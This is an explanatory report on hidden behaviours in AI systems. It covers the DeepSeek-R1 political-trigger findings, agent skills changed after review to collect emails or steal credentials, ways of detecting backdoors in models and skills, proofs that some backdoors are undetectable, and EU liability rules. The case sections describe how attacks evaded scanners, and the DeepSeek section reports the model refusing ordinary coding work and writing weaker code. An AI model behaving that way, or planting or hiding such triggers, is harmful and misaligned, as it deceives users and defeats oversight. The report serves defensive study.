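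It can be hard to establish afterwards which responses were part of such an incident. The Decoder reports that Grok also questioned the historical consensus on the number of people killed in the Holocaust, and that xAI did not clarify whether the same change was responsible.

xAI developed, built and ran Grok, so it was not a custom chatbot. The incident is still relevant to a deployer that has carefully checked an outside builder, because anyone who can edit the prompt later, including an employee acting without permission, can change the product's behaviour overnight. The payroll company might learn of such a change to its tax chatbot only from its own staff's complaints.

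### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive subjects

DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, provides the clearest example of conditional behaviour in a widely available model, though the behaviour may be accidental. The American security company CrowdStrike reported in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) that the model wrote less secure code when its system prompt mentioned subjects that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive.

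The researchers gave the model 50 programming tasks, such as handling a database or encrypting data. The system prompt said that the model was a coding assistant, and in most versions it also said who the code was for, such as a financial institution or an organisation based in Taiwan. These details were irrelevant to the tasks. The team ran every task five times with each of the 121 versions of the prompt, producing 30,250 replies per model. They ran the full model directly, so filters in DeepSeek's own app could not have affected the results.

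Without any of the added details, 19 per cent of the replies contained vulnerable code. When the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate was 27.2 per cent. The increase is 8.2 percentage points, or 43 per cent of the original rate, which CrowdStrike describes as almost 50 per cent. A customer who mentioned Tibet would still usually have received code without a severe flaw.

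The Tibet figure is not very strong evidence on its own. Each version of the prompt produced 250 replies, so a rate of 27.2 per cent means 68 were vulnerable. If the baseline also came from 250 replies, chance alone would produce a gap this large about three times in 100, and the team tried 121 versions. The pattern across versions is more persuasive than any single rate. CrowdStrike found statistically significant differences for several additions, including mentions of Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, and chance would be unlikely to produce differences for these subjects in particular.

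Another language model rated the code on a scale from exceptionally secure to critically vulnerable. When checked against a human's scores for 85 of the replies, it correctly identified vulnerable code 91 per cent of the time. The 9 per cent error rate is slightly larger than the difference for Tibet, but if the model was equally unreliable with and without the political details, its errors would be more likely to hide a difference than to create one.

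In a follow-up test, CrowdStrike asked DeepSeek-R1 to build a complete website for a Uyghur community, in a request that included several sensitive subjects. The site worked but had no real login protection, so anyone could open the page for managing users' accounts. Every repetition of the test produced a site with severe flaws, and 35 per cent of the sites stored passwords insecurely. A website for a football fan club also had flaws, though CrowdStrike considered them much less serious.

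The effect on refusals was far larger than the effect on the code. DeepSeek-R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45 per cent of cases, while Western models almost always agreed. In some of the refused cases, the reasoning that researchers could read before the answer included a note that the group was sensitive, a decision to focus on the technical question and a plan for a full solution, yet the model replied only that it could not help. No outside filter was running, so the refusal must have come from the model's weights.

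CrowdStrike does not claim that DeepSeek planted this behaviour, and thinks it unlikely that the company trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that DeepSeek may have trained the model to comply with Chinese law, which requires AI services to "adhere to core socialist values". The model may then have learned to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with bad things in general and, as an unintended result, to do worse work when they appear. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on one narrow matter makes a model behave badly in others. CrowdStrike says that it lacks the information to determine the cause.

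The insecure code does not meet the definition of a backdoor, because nobody has shown that it was deliberate. A defective payment system is just as bad for the customer either way, but the cause of the flaw affects who should have prevented it. A developer can't disclose a flaw it doesn't know about, though it could have tested for one.

The finding matters for custom chatbots because the triggering words were in the system prompt. An honest firm that built a coding assistant for a Tibetan charity, and said so in the system prompt, would trigger the behaviour in every conversation. CrowdStrike found the same pattern, often more extreme, in a smaller, 70-billion-weight model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's answers.

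Public lists of AI incidents can make test findings look like confirmed harm. OECD's *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025), an entry based on CrowdStrike's results from that September, classifies the matter as an incident because of indirect harm. But the entry describes harm that insecure code could cause if somebody used it, and CrowdStrike's evidence came from tests rather than from people who had been harmed.

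### A skill that changed after review

The remaining two cases involve skills that looked harmless when people could first check them. AIR, a security firm, ran the first as a test and published its account in June 2026. It made a skill that offered to help people without technical training design a web page. It submitted the skill to a popular collection on GitHub, whose maintainers accepted it after a few days. AIR also advertised the skill on Instagram.

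The skill contained nothing malicious at that point, and every scanner that AIR tried rated it safe. But the skill relied on material that AIR controlled and kept outside the package the scanners examined. After people had installed the skill, AIR changed that material, and the agents then sent their users' email addresses to AIR. AIR did no other harm and used the addresses to count the agents it had reached. It counted about 26,000, including some on corporate accounts.

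Outsiders have confirmed part of this account. Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, traced the test through GitHub records, including the submission, its review and the skill itself, which was still available in late September. The Hacker News (2026) concluded that the method was sound because the scanners AIR named check only the package submitted to them. Three weeks earlier, another security firm, Trail of Bits, had got malicious skills past several scanners, including some of those AIR named.

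The Hacker News points out that nobody has independently confirmed that the test reached 26,000 agents, that corporate accounts were among them, or that AIR could have taken full control of every agent. AIR was about to launch its own managed marketplace for skills and advertised it at the end of its account, so it benefits if readers fear existing ones. Reaching only 26 agents would have demonstrated the same weakness, but it would be much weaker evidence of how far a malicious skill can spread.

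The behaviour of AIR's skill depended on when AIR chose to change it, not on the user's words or circumstances. Even a perfect reading of the skill on the day it was approved would not have revealed the change. The tax firm could similarly publish honest guidance, wait for the payroll company to approve the chatbot, and then add its rule about foreign income.

### Cloned skills that turned malicious

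A real attack in July 2026 also relied on a change after publication. *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain*, from the security company Zenity, reconstructs the campaign on skills.sh, a public registry run by the software company Vercel. The attacker copied the skills of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and published them under a similar name.

The copies appeared on the registry on 5 July, with skill files identical to the genuine ones. On 11 July, the attacker added harmful setup instructions to them. An agent that followed these instructions would download a program that searched the computer for passwords, access keys and other credentials, and sent any it found to the attacker. That same day, the skills ranked eighth on the registry's trending list. They continued to trend until Zenity noticed them late on 1 August, three weeks later.

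The same attacker had much less success on PyPI, a long-established site for sharing Python software, where others detected one malicious package in under two hours and a second within an hour.

Zenity reports more than 1.7 million installations for this family of skills, but stresses that the registry counts installations rather than users. The total combines several skills that came from one source and often referred to each other, so someone who installed all of them would be counted several times. An installation also does not mean that the malicious program ran, and Zenity does not know how many people lost data.

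The behaviour was partly conditional. The main file of each skill described ordinary work, while the harmful instruction was in a separate guide that an agent was supposed to open only when the user needed to install or start Paperclip. A tester who already had Paperclip running and asked the agent to plan some tasks might have seen nothing wrong. The attacker had also changed the copied software to run one harmful part only once in each project folder, so repeating a test in the same folder would not have triggered it again.

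The separate setup guide may have been a way of hiding the attack, as Zenity believes, or the attacker may have chosen it mainly because it worked. Skills commonly split their instructions into files that an agent opens when it needs them, and a setup guide is an obvious place for installation steps. The backdoor had a very common trigger, which made it more profitable than one that responds to a secret word, but also easier for researchers to find.

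Intent is much clearer here than in the Grok and DeepSeek cases. The attacker imitated another organisation's name, set up a server to receive stolen credentials and kept adding ways for the malicious program to start. Zenity ran the skills in an isolated environment and recorded the theft as it happened. Its account has some independent support, because Amazon's scanning service and another researcher had already reported the related packages on PyPI. Vercel and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, removed the skills and the code behind them within 12 hours of hearing from Zenity.

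Zenity has a commercial interest too. Zenity (2026) announced the research together with AI Total, its free service that runs skills in isolation and monitors their behaviour, and presented the findings as evidence that scanners which only read a skill are not enough. Its broader claims are harder to assess than the Paperclip case. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that Zenity found dozens of other skills with malicious or dangerous behaviour, but a skill can be dangerous without anyone intending it.

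Removing the skills from the registry did not delete the copies people had already installed. Users have to delete those themselves, and Zenity advises them to treat the whole computer as compromised if the malicious program ran on it.

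## Tests of whether checking finds a hidden behaviour

Before the payroll company offers the tax chatbot to its workers, it can at least ask the chatbot some questions. If no hidden behaviour appears, the strength of that evidence depends mainly on how often the questions contain the trigger.

### How many questions a tester needs

If a trigger occurs in a share p of inputs, the probability that n independent tests all miss it is (1 − p)^n. If p is 1 in 100,000, a set of 10,000 tests has about a 90 per cent chance of missing the trigger, and a tester needs about 300,000 tests for a 95 per cent chance of including it at least once. In a product with a million conversations a day, the same trigger would occur about ten times a day.

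By the same formula, a tester who sees no failures in n tests can be 95 per cent confident only that the true rate is below about 3/n. After 10,000 clean tests, a behaviour could still appear in as many as one conversation in 3,300, or about 300 a day in the busy product.

These figures depend on four assumptions: the test questions come from the same mix as users' questions, each test has an independent chance of including the trigger, the model misbehaves whenever the trigger appears, and the tester notices when it does. The last two are easy to correct for. If the behaviour appears in 80 per cent of triggered conversations and the tester recognises half of those, 750,000 tests are needed instead of 300,000.

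A deliberately chosen trigger violates the first two assumptions, and running more tests can't make up for that. An attacker can pick a phrase that no tester would type and then enter it themselves, for instance in a support ticket. The share p is then zero in testing and as high as the attacker likes in use. If the trigger is a date, the tests are no longer independent. The agents in *SilentCall* made their malicious call only when the system date was in 2026, so a million tests with a 2025 date would have missed it, while every conversation in 2026 would have contained the trigger. But a tester who suspected a date trigger could have changed the date given to the model, and would probably have found the behaviour at the first attempt.

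Good guesses about triggers are therefore more useful than a large number of tests. The payroll company could list a hundred things that make a tax return unusual and ask a few questions about each, and foreign income would almost certainly be on the list. The guess may not have to be exact. In one experiment, *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to stop refusing harmful requests when a prompt contained a name for Joe Biden. Names for Donald Trump and Barack Obama also activated the behaviour, in up to 97 per cent of cases.

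### Reading prompts and skills

Someone who can read the instructions can look for a hidden behaviour without waiting for its trigger. However, the marketplaces have far more skills than people could read. Language models can read them all, but they raise false alarms, as GPT-4 did when Zhang and colleagues used it to screen GPT prompts.

*Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé, 2026) describes a way to do this with less computation. When a model processes text, it gives each earlier piece a weight, called attention, that determines how much that piece influences what comes next. An instruction can only work if the model attends to it, so the detector runs the whole skill through a very small model and records which passages receive the most attention. It sends the top five to a larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which checks whether any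 are malicious. Anyone who has the skill's text can run the check.

In the laboratory test, 21 of 141 skills contained a planted malicious instruction. The detector found 11 of them and flagged none of the 120 clean skills. When the larger model read ten passages per skill instead of five, the detector found 12. The small model ranked the planted passage in its top ten in about 20 of the 21 cases, so in most of the nine misses the larger model read the malicious instruction and judged it harmless.

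The team then scanned 134,934 skills from three marketplaces for about $34. Two of the researchers reviewed 359 flagged skills and confirmed 131 as malicious. Of those 131, 82 were hidden, meaning they looked like ordinary tools. Of the other flagged skills, 80 were security-testing tools, 27 were false alarms, and the reviewers could not reach a decision on 121.

The reported precision of 83 per cent excludes both the security tools and the disputed skills. Precision would be 47 per cent if all 121 disputed skills were harmless and 90 per cent if all were malicious. The reviewers read the text of the skills but did not run them, which may explain why so many remained disputed.

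Of the 82 hidden skills, the detector found 68, while the same larger model found only 37 when it read each skill in full. A harmful line is apparently easier to overlook among pages of harmless documentation. But one or both of these methods had flagged all 131 confirmed skills, so nobody knows how many malicious skills both missed. The laboratory figure of about half is a better guide to how many they missed than 68 out of 82. Two existing products, SkillSpector and Cisco Skill Scanner, caught 13 and 10 of 65 malicious skills in a reviewed sample, while the new detector caught 62. The comparison probably overstates the new detector's advantage, because either it or the full reading had flagged every reviewed skill.

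"Hidden" here means disguised, not necessarily dormant. Some 69 of the 82 stole credentials or installed malware, but the researchers do not report how many waited for a trigger. One skill was presented as a tool for preparing software for release but uploaded every password file in the project. Another, for analysing shares, sent all its requests through an attacker's server because of a single line of settings. A judge that can identify a password file can recognise such behaviour as dangerous, but the tax firm's sentence about complicated returns contains no similar sign of danger.

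### Watching a model's internal activity

A rule stored in the model's weights can't be read as text, but the model's internal state may still change when the trigger appears. In 2024, Anthropic researchers, including several who had worked on *Sleeper Agents*, tried to detect that change with probes, which are very simple classifiers. A probe multiplies each number in the model's internal state, h, by a fitted weight and adds the results to get a score, w·h. A high score suggests that the model is about to misbehave.

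According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the probes reached an AUROC above 99 per cent on the sleeper-agent models, so a randomly chosen case of misbehaviour would score higher than a randomly chosen ordinary case more than 99 times in 100. The probes worked even when fitted to generic pairs of contrasting examples that did not contain the trigger.

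Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, object that such methods need prompts that activate the backdoor, which a defender would not normally have. A probe could still raise an alarm when a user supplies the trigger, but the payroll company couldn't use it to find out beforehand whether the model has a backdoor. Only whoever runs the model can install a probe, because it needs access to the model's internal state.

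A probe may also respond to something other than the backdoor. In the Lazarus experiments, Zeng and colleagues fitted probes to the model's state just before the layer containing the edited neurons, where the edit had not yet had any effect. The probes still distinguished contexts with the trigger from those without it. They also did better than chance on text that stopped before the trigger, presumably because the surrounding task indicated that the trigger would follow. A probe fitted to known triggers may therefore be detecting the subject of the text rather than a planted behaviour, although this is less likely in the Anthropic work because it used generic pairs.

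Later work looked for more specific signals. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switch from English to French or German when a trigger appears. It used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal state into many separate features. Some features distinguished triggered prompts from other prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. Removing certain other features suppressed it. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to find an unknown trigger from a known bad behaviour. They considered only triggers with a meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. Their tools succeeded on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

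In the 2025 paper *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues tested human auditors instead of a single tool. They trained a model to exploit errors in the software that scores answers during training, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams discovered the objective using sparse autoencoders, probing conversations and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which had neither the weights nor the training data, failed. The payroll company's access is closest to the fourth team's. The hidden objective was probably easier to find than a rare backdoor, because it showed up in many kinds of conversation.

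### A scanner for open-weight models

Bullwinkel and colleagues, most of whom worked at Microsoft, wanted a check that needs only a model's files and no knowledge of the trigger. Trying every possible trigger is infeasible, because a vocabulary of 32,000 pieces of text allows about 3 × 10^22 triggers that are five pieces long. Their scanner instead relies on backdoored models' tendency to memorise the examples used to plant the backdoor.

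The scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and lets the model continue. Backdoored models often reproduce poisoned training examples at this point, trigger included. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings.
2. It looks for fragments that keep recurring in the output.
3. It puts each fragment in front of ordinary prompts and measures three effects. A likely trigger makes the model pay little attention to the fragment while processing the rest of the prompt, makes the output more predictable, and makes it very different from the normal output.
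4. It takes the ten best candidates and tests whether any of them really changes the model's behaviour.

The third step measures predictability using entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each possible next piece of text. H is 2 bits if four continuations are equally likely, and falls to zero if the trigger makes one continuation certain.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models that had a planted fixed reply, with no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code when triggered. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights. Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, since a scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would still flag none of the 13 about 5 per cent of the time.

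Parts of a trigger often activated the behaviour, which helps testers in general. For the smallest model, a single piece of the trigger was enough about half the time. The scanner therefore doesn't need to reconstruct the whole phrase, but Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train a model not to respond to partial triggers.

The scanner can search without knowing the planted behaviour, but its verdict in the fourth step depends on a suitable measure. To detect fixed replies, the scanner checked whether answers to different questions became alike. To detect insecure code, it used another program to count flaws and raised an alarm if the rate at least doubled. Neither measure would detect a missing tax credit. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says the method works best on fixed replies and recommends using it as one part of a broader defence.

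Later work points to more serious gaps. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the premise that a backdoored model will reveal its backdoor if it simply generates text. Only one of 512 samples from a model with a planted obsession with Harry Potter was related to the backdoor. The samples were short and did not follow Microsoft's full procedure, so the result is evidence against the premise but does not test the scanner itself. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) points out that methods for reconstructing a trigger assume it is a particular word or sequence of words, so they do not directly apply when the planted behaviour affects a whole kind of task. The tax firm's backdoor is of this type, because it responds to a subject that customers can raise in any words.

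Hughes and colleagues ran the largest comparison, building roughly 800 backdoored models from six base models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. They assumed a defender who has the weights and knows what behaviour to look for, but doesn't have the training data or a clean copy of the model. Three methods that use the model's own calculations to search for a trigger never recovered it. They instead found jailbreaks, which are strings that make the model misbehave in general.

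A simpler look-up did better. It tried about 24,000 random vocabulary items and ranked them by how often each produced the bad behaviour. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack. But the team had added the trigger to the list, so this shows only that a defender could often recognise the trigger after trying it. In one model, ranking first did not set the trigger apart, because 97 per cent of the random items also produced the bad behaviour.

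Hughes and colleagues also found indirect warning signs. A model that almost any odd string can jailbreak is suspicious in itself, and some backdoored models' scores on a truthfulness test shifted by up to ten points. A buyer would need a comparable clean model to notice that shift.

### Comparing a model with its original

A buyer who has the original model can look for differences from it instead of looking for triggers. If a downloaded copy should be identical to the original, the buyer can easily check by comparing the two files' hashes. A hash is a short number computed from a file, and in practice it changes if the file changes at all. This check doesn't help with the compressed or fine-tuned versions that many people want, because they legitimately differ from the original almost everywhere.

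Sun and colleagues give the fine-tuned model and the original the same prompts from 141 kinds of task and measure how much their probabilities for the next piece of text differ. They then take the three tasks with the largest differences and search the replies for words or phrases that the fine-tuned model keeps using and the original never does. If one appears in at least 60 per cent of the fine-tuned model's replies to a task, they flag the model. In tests on 216 poisoned models from two families, the method detected stronger attacks more often. It raised few false alarms on clean models.

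The method doesn't need the weights, but it requires the original model, access to both models' probabilities, and a task list that includes the poisoned task. If the list included questions about foreign income, the method might catch the tax firm, because the name of the paid review would keep appearing. It would not detect the missing tax credit, because it looks only for what the fine-tuned model has added.

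Comparing weights may work better against Lazarus, which rewrites a handful of dormant neurons. Zeng and colleagues point out that fine-tuning and compression change many weights a little, while their edit changes a few by a lot. They recommend that sites hosting models compare each one with its stated base model.

However, in the audits they published with Lazarus, the AI agents had no original model for comparison. Each agent received one model at a time, with no hint about the attack, and had up to two hours to inspect the weights and run the model. It could answer that somebody had tampered with the model, that the model was clean, or that it couldn't tell. The table gives the number of models with each result. "No decision" includes four audits that failed.

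| Auditor | Models | Judged edited | Judged clean | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 114 edited | 83 | 0 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 103 clean | 1 | 0 | 102 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 114 edited | 64 | 47 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 103 clean | 2 | 96 | 5 |

When Astra flagged a model, it was almost always right, but it never declared any model clean, so a buyer who required its approval could not buy any model. Opus approved 143 models, 47 of which contained a backdoor. That share would be far lower on a real site, where presumably few models have been altered, but Opus would still approve about 41 per cent of the altered ones.

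The researchers also built an automatic detector from the clues the AI agents had used to spot the edits and from the known design of the attack. It caught 32 of 35 edited models and wrongly flagged 3 of 31 clean ones. If one model in 1,000 were edited, a false-alarm rate of nearly 10 per cent would mean about 106 false alarms for every edited model caught. The test was also fairly easy, because all the edited models were variants of three base models and one attack, and the detector had trained on other variants of the same kind.

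Attackers can adapt once they know how a check works. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, developed a statistic that picks out part of the trigger phrase from a model's weights, without running the model. It succeeded for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. When the attacker's training also penalised a high value of the statistic, the statistic failed for both backdoors tested, which still worked every time. A site that publishes its detector may therefore help attackers evade it, though a secret detector is harder for outsiders to evaluate.

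### A proof that some backdoors cannot be found

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some backdoors would escape any practical detector, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. Better detectors might still prevent the failures described above.

In one example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a program that approves or rejects loans. The firm plants a backdoor and keeps a secret key. With the key, it can get any application approved by making a tiny change, such as altering the last digits of the amount requested. It could sell this service to applicants. The bank tests the program on ordinary applications and finds nothing wrong.

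Let h be an honestly trained program and h′ one with a backdoor. A detector D examines one of them and outputs 1 if it classifies the program as backdoored. The backdoor is formally "undetectable" if, for every D that runs in a feasible time, the difference between Pr[D(h′) = 1] and Pr[D(h) = 1] is negligible. Every such detector then flags the honest program almost exactly as often as the backdoored one.

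The first proof covers testers who can only submit inputs and see the answers. It uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. Roughly, the altered program checks whether part of the input is a valid signature for the rest. If so, it gives the answer the attacker chose, and otherwise it behaves exactly like the original. A tester would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the two programs differ. This construction can be added to any classifier, though someone who can read the program might notice the signature check.

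The second proof covers detectors with access to everything, including the weights and the training data. The attacker follows the normal training procedure and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. For one kind of network, the proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. For another, it assumes that nobody can efficiently find a small group of fully connected nodes that someone has inserted into a large random graph. Cryptographers consider both assumptions reasonable, but nobody has proved them.

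The second result is much narrower than the first, because it applies only to two simple kinds of network with a single layer of trained weights. A language model has many layers and produces text rather than a yes or no. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the idea to language models, but it makes a stronger assumption and requires a form of obfuscation, which means scrambling a program so thoroughly that someone reading the code learns almost nothing beyond what the program does. Developers don't normally scramble open-weight models like this, so a buyer is unlikely to download a model with this kind of backdoor, though the result shows that one is possible in principle.

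Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that the most commonly studied backdoors in language models have no such protection. If an attacker plants a rule only by labelling training examples, the training procedure must be able to learn the rule from those examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples could run the same procedure and learn it too. Experiments on four models with 7 to 9 billion weights supported this. The defender could reconstruct secret rules that were simple enough for the attacker to plant, and the attacker failed to plant rules that depended on a hard cryptographic problem.

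The argument doesn't help a defender look for an unknown backdoor, because the defender needs inputs labelled by whether they trigger the behaviour. Kaneko says these inputs might come from adversarial testing or from investigation after an incident. The argument also excludes backdoors written directly into the weights, such as Lazarus.

Goldwasser and colleagues' proofs would do little to help a builder like the tax firm hide a behaviour. An undetectable backdoor has to respond to inputs that almost never occur in normal use, or ordinary accuracy tests would reveal it. The tax firm needs real customers to trigger the behaviour unknowingly, so the trigger has to be something they commonly write, and a tester can write it too. The proofs matter most when the attacker can supply the trigger, as in the loan example or when an agent reads a web page the attacker controls. In those cases, passing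 an audit cannot prove that a model has no backdoor.

### Reducing harm without finding the backdoor

In response to their result, Goldwasser and colleagues suggested ways to neutralise backdoors without finding them. A builder could prove that it had trained the model correctly and with random numbers it did not choose. A buyer could retrain the model a little, but the researchers show that their signature backdoor can survive this, much as the *Sleeper Agents* behaviours survived safety training. Adding random noise to each input can also disrupt a trigger, unless the attacker knows how much noise to expect and designs a trigger that withstands it.

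*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proved that for some problems a buyer can remove or weaken a backdoor without access to the weights. If the correct answers follow a linear function f, for example, the buyer can find f(x) by picking a random r, asking the model for f(x + r) and f(r), and subtracting the second from the first. The model receives only random-looking inputs, so the attacker cannot arrange for it to receive the trigger. This method relies on a known mathematical property of the correct answers, which tax advice does not have.

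Removing parts of a language model is less reliable. Hughes and colleagues found that cutting out half the attention components reduced the activity of a backdoor against refusals from about 21 to 10 per cent, but the model lost about a quarter of its score on a general knowledge test. When they cut 90 per cent of the model, the activity of a backdoor that made its answers hostile rose from 46 per cent to between 61 and 81 per cent.

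Narrow permissions limit the damage from a backdoor even if nobody finds it. If the busy product encounters its trigger ten times a day and its agent can read passwords and contact any server, an attacker may get ten sets of passwords a day. If the agent has neither permission, all ten attempts fail. Zeng and colleagues recommend keeping credentials and important systems out of an agent's reach, logging its commands and network connections, and requiring a person's approval before it changes files or sends data out.

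*SilentCall* similarly proposes inspecting an agent's tool calls rather than its weights. Such monitoring can fail if a malicious call looks normal. In an earlier attack that the paper cites, agents sent out users' data through calls disguised as searches, and two existing filters, NeMo Guardrails and LLM Guard, did not stop it.

Restricting the tax chatbot's permissions can't stop bad advice, because the chatbot only has to talk to give it. Asking the nurse to approve each answer would not help either, since the nurse doesn't know that a credit is missing. The payroll company would have to put a safeguard outside the model, such as a fixed checklist of credits that appears whenever someone enters foreign income.

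A signed provenance record, which Zeng and colleagues recommend, protects against a different group of attackers. It would make it harder for a stranger to pass off an altered copy as the original, and would leave fewer people who could have planted a hidden behaviour. But the record has to cover everything the product loads. In AIR's test, the material that changed was outside the skill's package, so a signature on the package would still have been valid after the skill began to collect email addresses.

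## What the law requires and who is liable for harm

Suppose the payroll company tested the tax chatbot sensibly, missed the hidden rule about foreign income and offered the chatbot to its workers. The nurse overpaid tax and bought an unnecessary review. The nurse wants the money back, and the company wants to know whether it was legally required to find the rule.

No court in the European Union, the United States or Canada appears to have ruled on a behaviour deliberately planted in a chatbot. Lawyers would have to argue from general rules and from a few decisions about chatbots that misled or harmed people in other ways. The tax firm would probably lose under most of these rules, because deceiving customers for profit is already illegal. The liability of the honest parties is much less certain.

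### Which EU rules apply now

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, and its provisions take effect in stages. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed some of them, partly because the technical standards that companies needed were late. The table lists the main EU rules that could matter to the tax chatbot.

| EU rule | Applies from | Does it cover the tax chatbot? |
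|---|---|---|
| AI Act: ban on harmful manipulation | 2 February 2025 | Yes, if the harm is significant |
| AI Act: duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Only the developer of the base model |
| AI Act: duty to tell people they are talking to an AI | 2 August 2026 | Yes |
| Product Liability Directive | Products first supplied from 9 December 2026 | Not for lost money |
| Cyber Resilience Act: care over third-party components | 11 December 2027 | Perhaps, but not for bad advice |
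| AI Act: duties on high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | No |

The AI Act assigns duties by role. A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name, whether or not it charges. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority for non-personal purposes. The Act treats the model and the system built around it separately, so one chatbot can have two providers. The developer is the provider of the base model. The tax firm, which sells the finished chatbot under its own name, is most likely the provider of the system. The payroll company is a deployer. The nurse is neither a provider nor a deployer.

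A custom GPT or plugin is harder to classify because it runs inside ChatGPT, which OpenAI provides, and the Act does not make clear whether a builder who only adds instructions has made a new system.

For an ordinary system, a provider's duties are light. The transparency rules have applied since 2 August 2026, according to the law firm COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, but the tax firm can satisfy the main one by telling users that they are talking to an AI. It does not have to publish the chatbot's instructions. Providers and deployers must also take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but since the 2026 amendments they no longer have to ensure that it reaches a sufficient level.

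### Duties that apply only to high-risk systems

The Act's demanding rules on testing, documentation and risk management apply to high-risk systems. These include systems for selecting job applicants, marking exams and judging whether someone should get credit. The high-risk list does not include systems that help people with their own tax returns.

The Act's clearest rule on planted behaviour is among its requirements for high-risk systems. Article 15 requires these systems to have measures, where appropriate, against the poisoning of training data and pre-trained components. An honest firm that built a recruitment chatbot on a stranger's altered model would therefore have to deal with that danger, while the tax firm would not, even if it built on the same model.

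A system can become high-risk after it is sold. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, a deployer becomes the provider if it changes an ordinary system's purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. A company also becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one. If the payroll company began using the tax chatbot to judge its clients' workers, it would take on the provider's duties.

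The tax firm would then have to help the new provider. The amended article requires the original provider to hand over enough technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give the new provider targeted technical access, including for testing. A company that supplies an AI model for a high-risk system must also agree in writing what information and access it will give. Breaking either duty can now lead to a fine. The original provider does not have to cooperate if it clearly stated that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

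The duty to disclose known failures would rarely reveal a backdoor, because the supplier either does not know about it or is hiding it. Technical access that included the weights and training data could help more, as it did in the test with human auditors. But the article does not guarantee access to either, and the two companies could disagree about how much access is reasonable.

None of this applies yet in December 2026. Article 25 takes effect with the rest of the high-risk rules, on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on sale before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A recruitment chatbot with a dormant rule could therefore stay in use for years without anyone having to test it under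 these provisions.

### The ban on harmful manipulation

Article 5 of the Act already applies to every AI system, high-risk or not. It prohibits selling or using a system whose purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. The prohibition applies only if that decision causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

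The tax firm's rule fits most of this definition, because the firm withholds the credit on purpose and the nurse would not have bought the review with full information. It is unclear whether the harm is significant. The Act's recitals include harm to financial interests, but a few hundred euros may not be enough. A regulator could add up the losses of all the firm's customers, since the article also covers significant harm to a group. DeepSeek-R1's weaker code for politically sensitive customers would be much harder to bring under the ban, because nobody has shown that the behaviour was deliberate.

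The ban covers use as well as sale, and it has no express exception for a deployer who was deceived. The payroll company could argue that it used no deceptive technique itself, but no court has ruled on that argument.

On 2 December 2026, the EU prohibited AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, or material showing child sexual abuse. Under the amendments that the European Parliament and Council adopted, a provider breaks this ban if it intends such output, or if the output is foreseeable and reproducible and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. A deployer breaks it only by using the system for that purpose. A similar rule for hidden behaviours would make the tax firm responsible for prevention rather than the payroll company, but the EU has not adopted one.

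A company that breaks the manipulation ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, and the limit for a small firm is the lower of the two. The nurse would get none of the fine. The older Unfair Commercial Practices Directive may be more useful to the nurse. It prohibits traders from leaving out information that a consumer needs for a purchase and requires member states to give victims access to compensation, but the nurse would still have to discover the omission.

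National authorities supervise the tax firm, because it built its chatbot on another company's model. The EU's AI Office generally supervises systems built on a model from the same company or corporate group, and systems built into very large online platforms. Grok on X is one example. The AI Office can order a company to give access to its system and explain it, search the company's premises and appoint outside experts. These powers would help it find a hidden instruction, but only once someone suspects there is one.

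### When altering a model makes someone its provider

Developers of general-purpose models must document their training and testing, give information to firms that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce systemic risks for as long as the model exists, and protect it adequately against cyberattack. If an employee planted a backdoor in such a model before its release, regulators could ask whether the developer's security was good enough.

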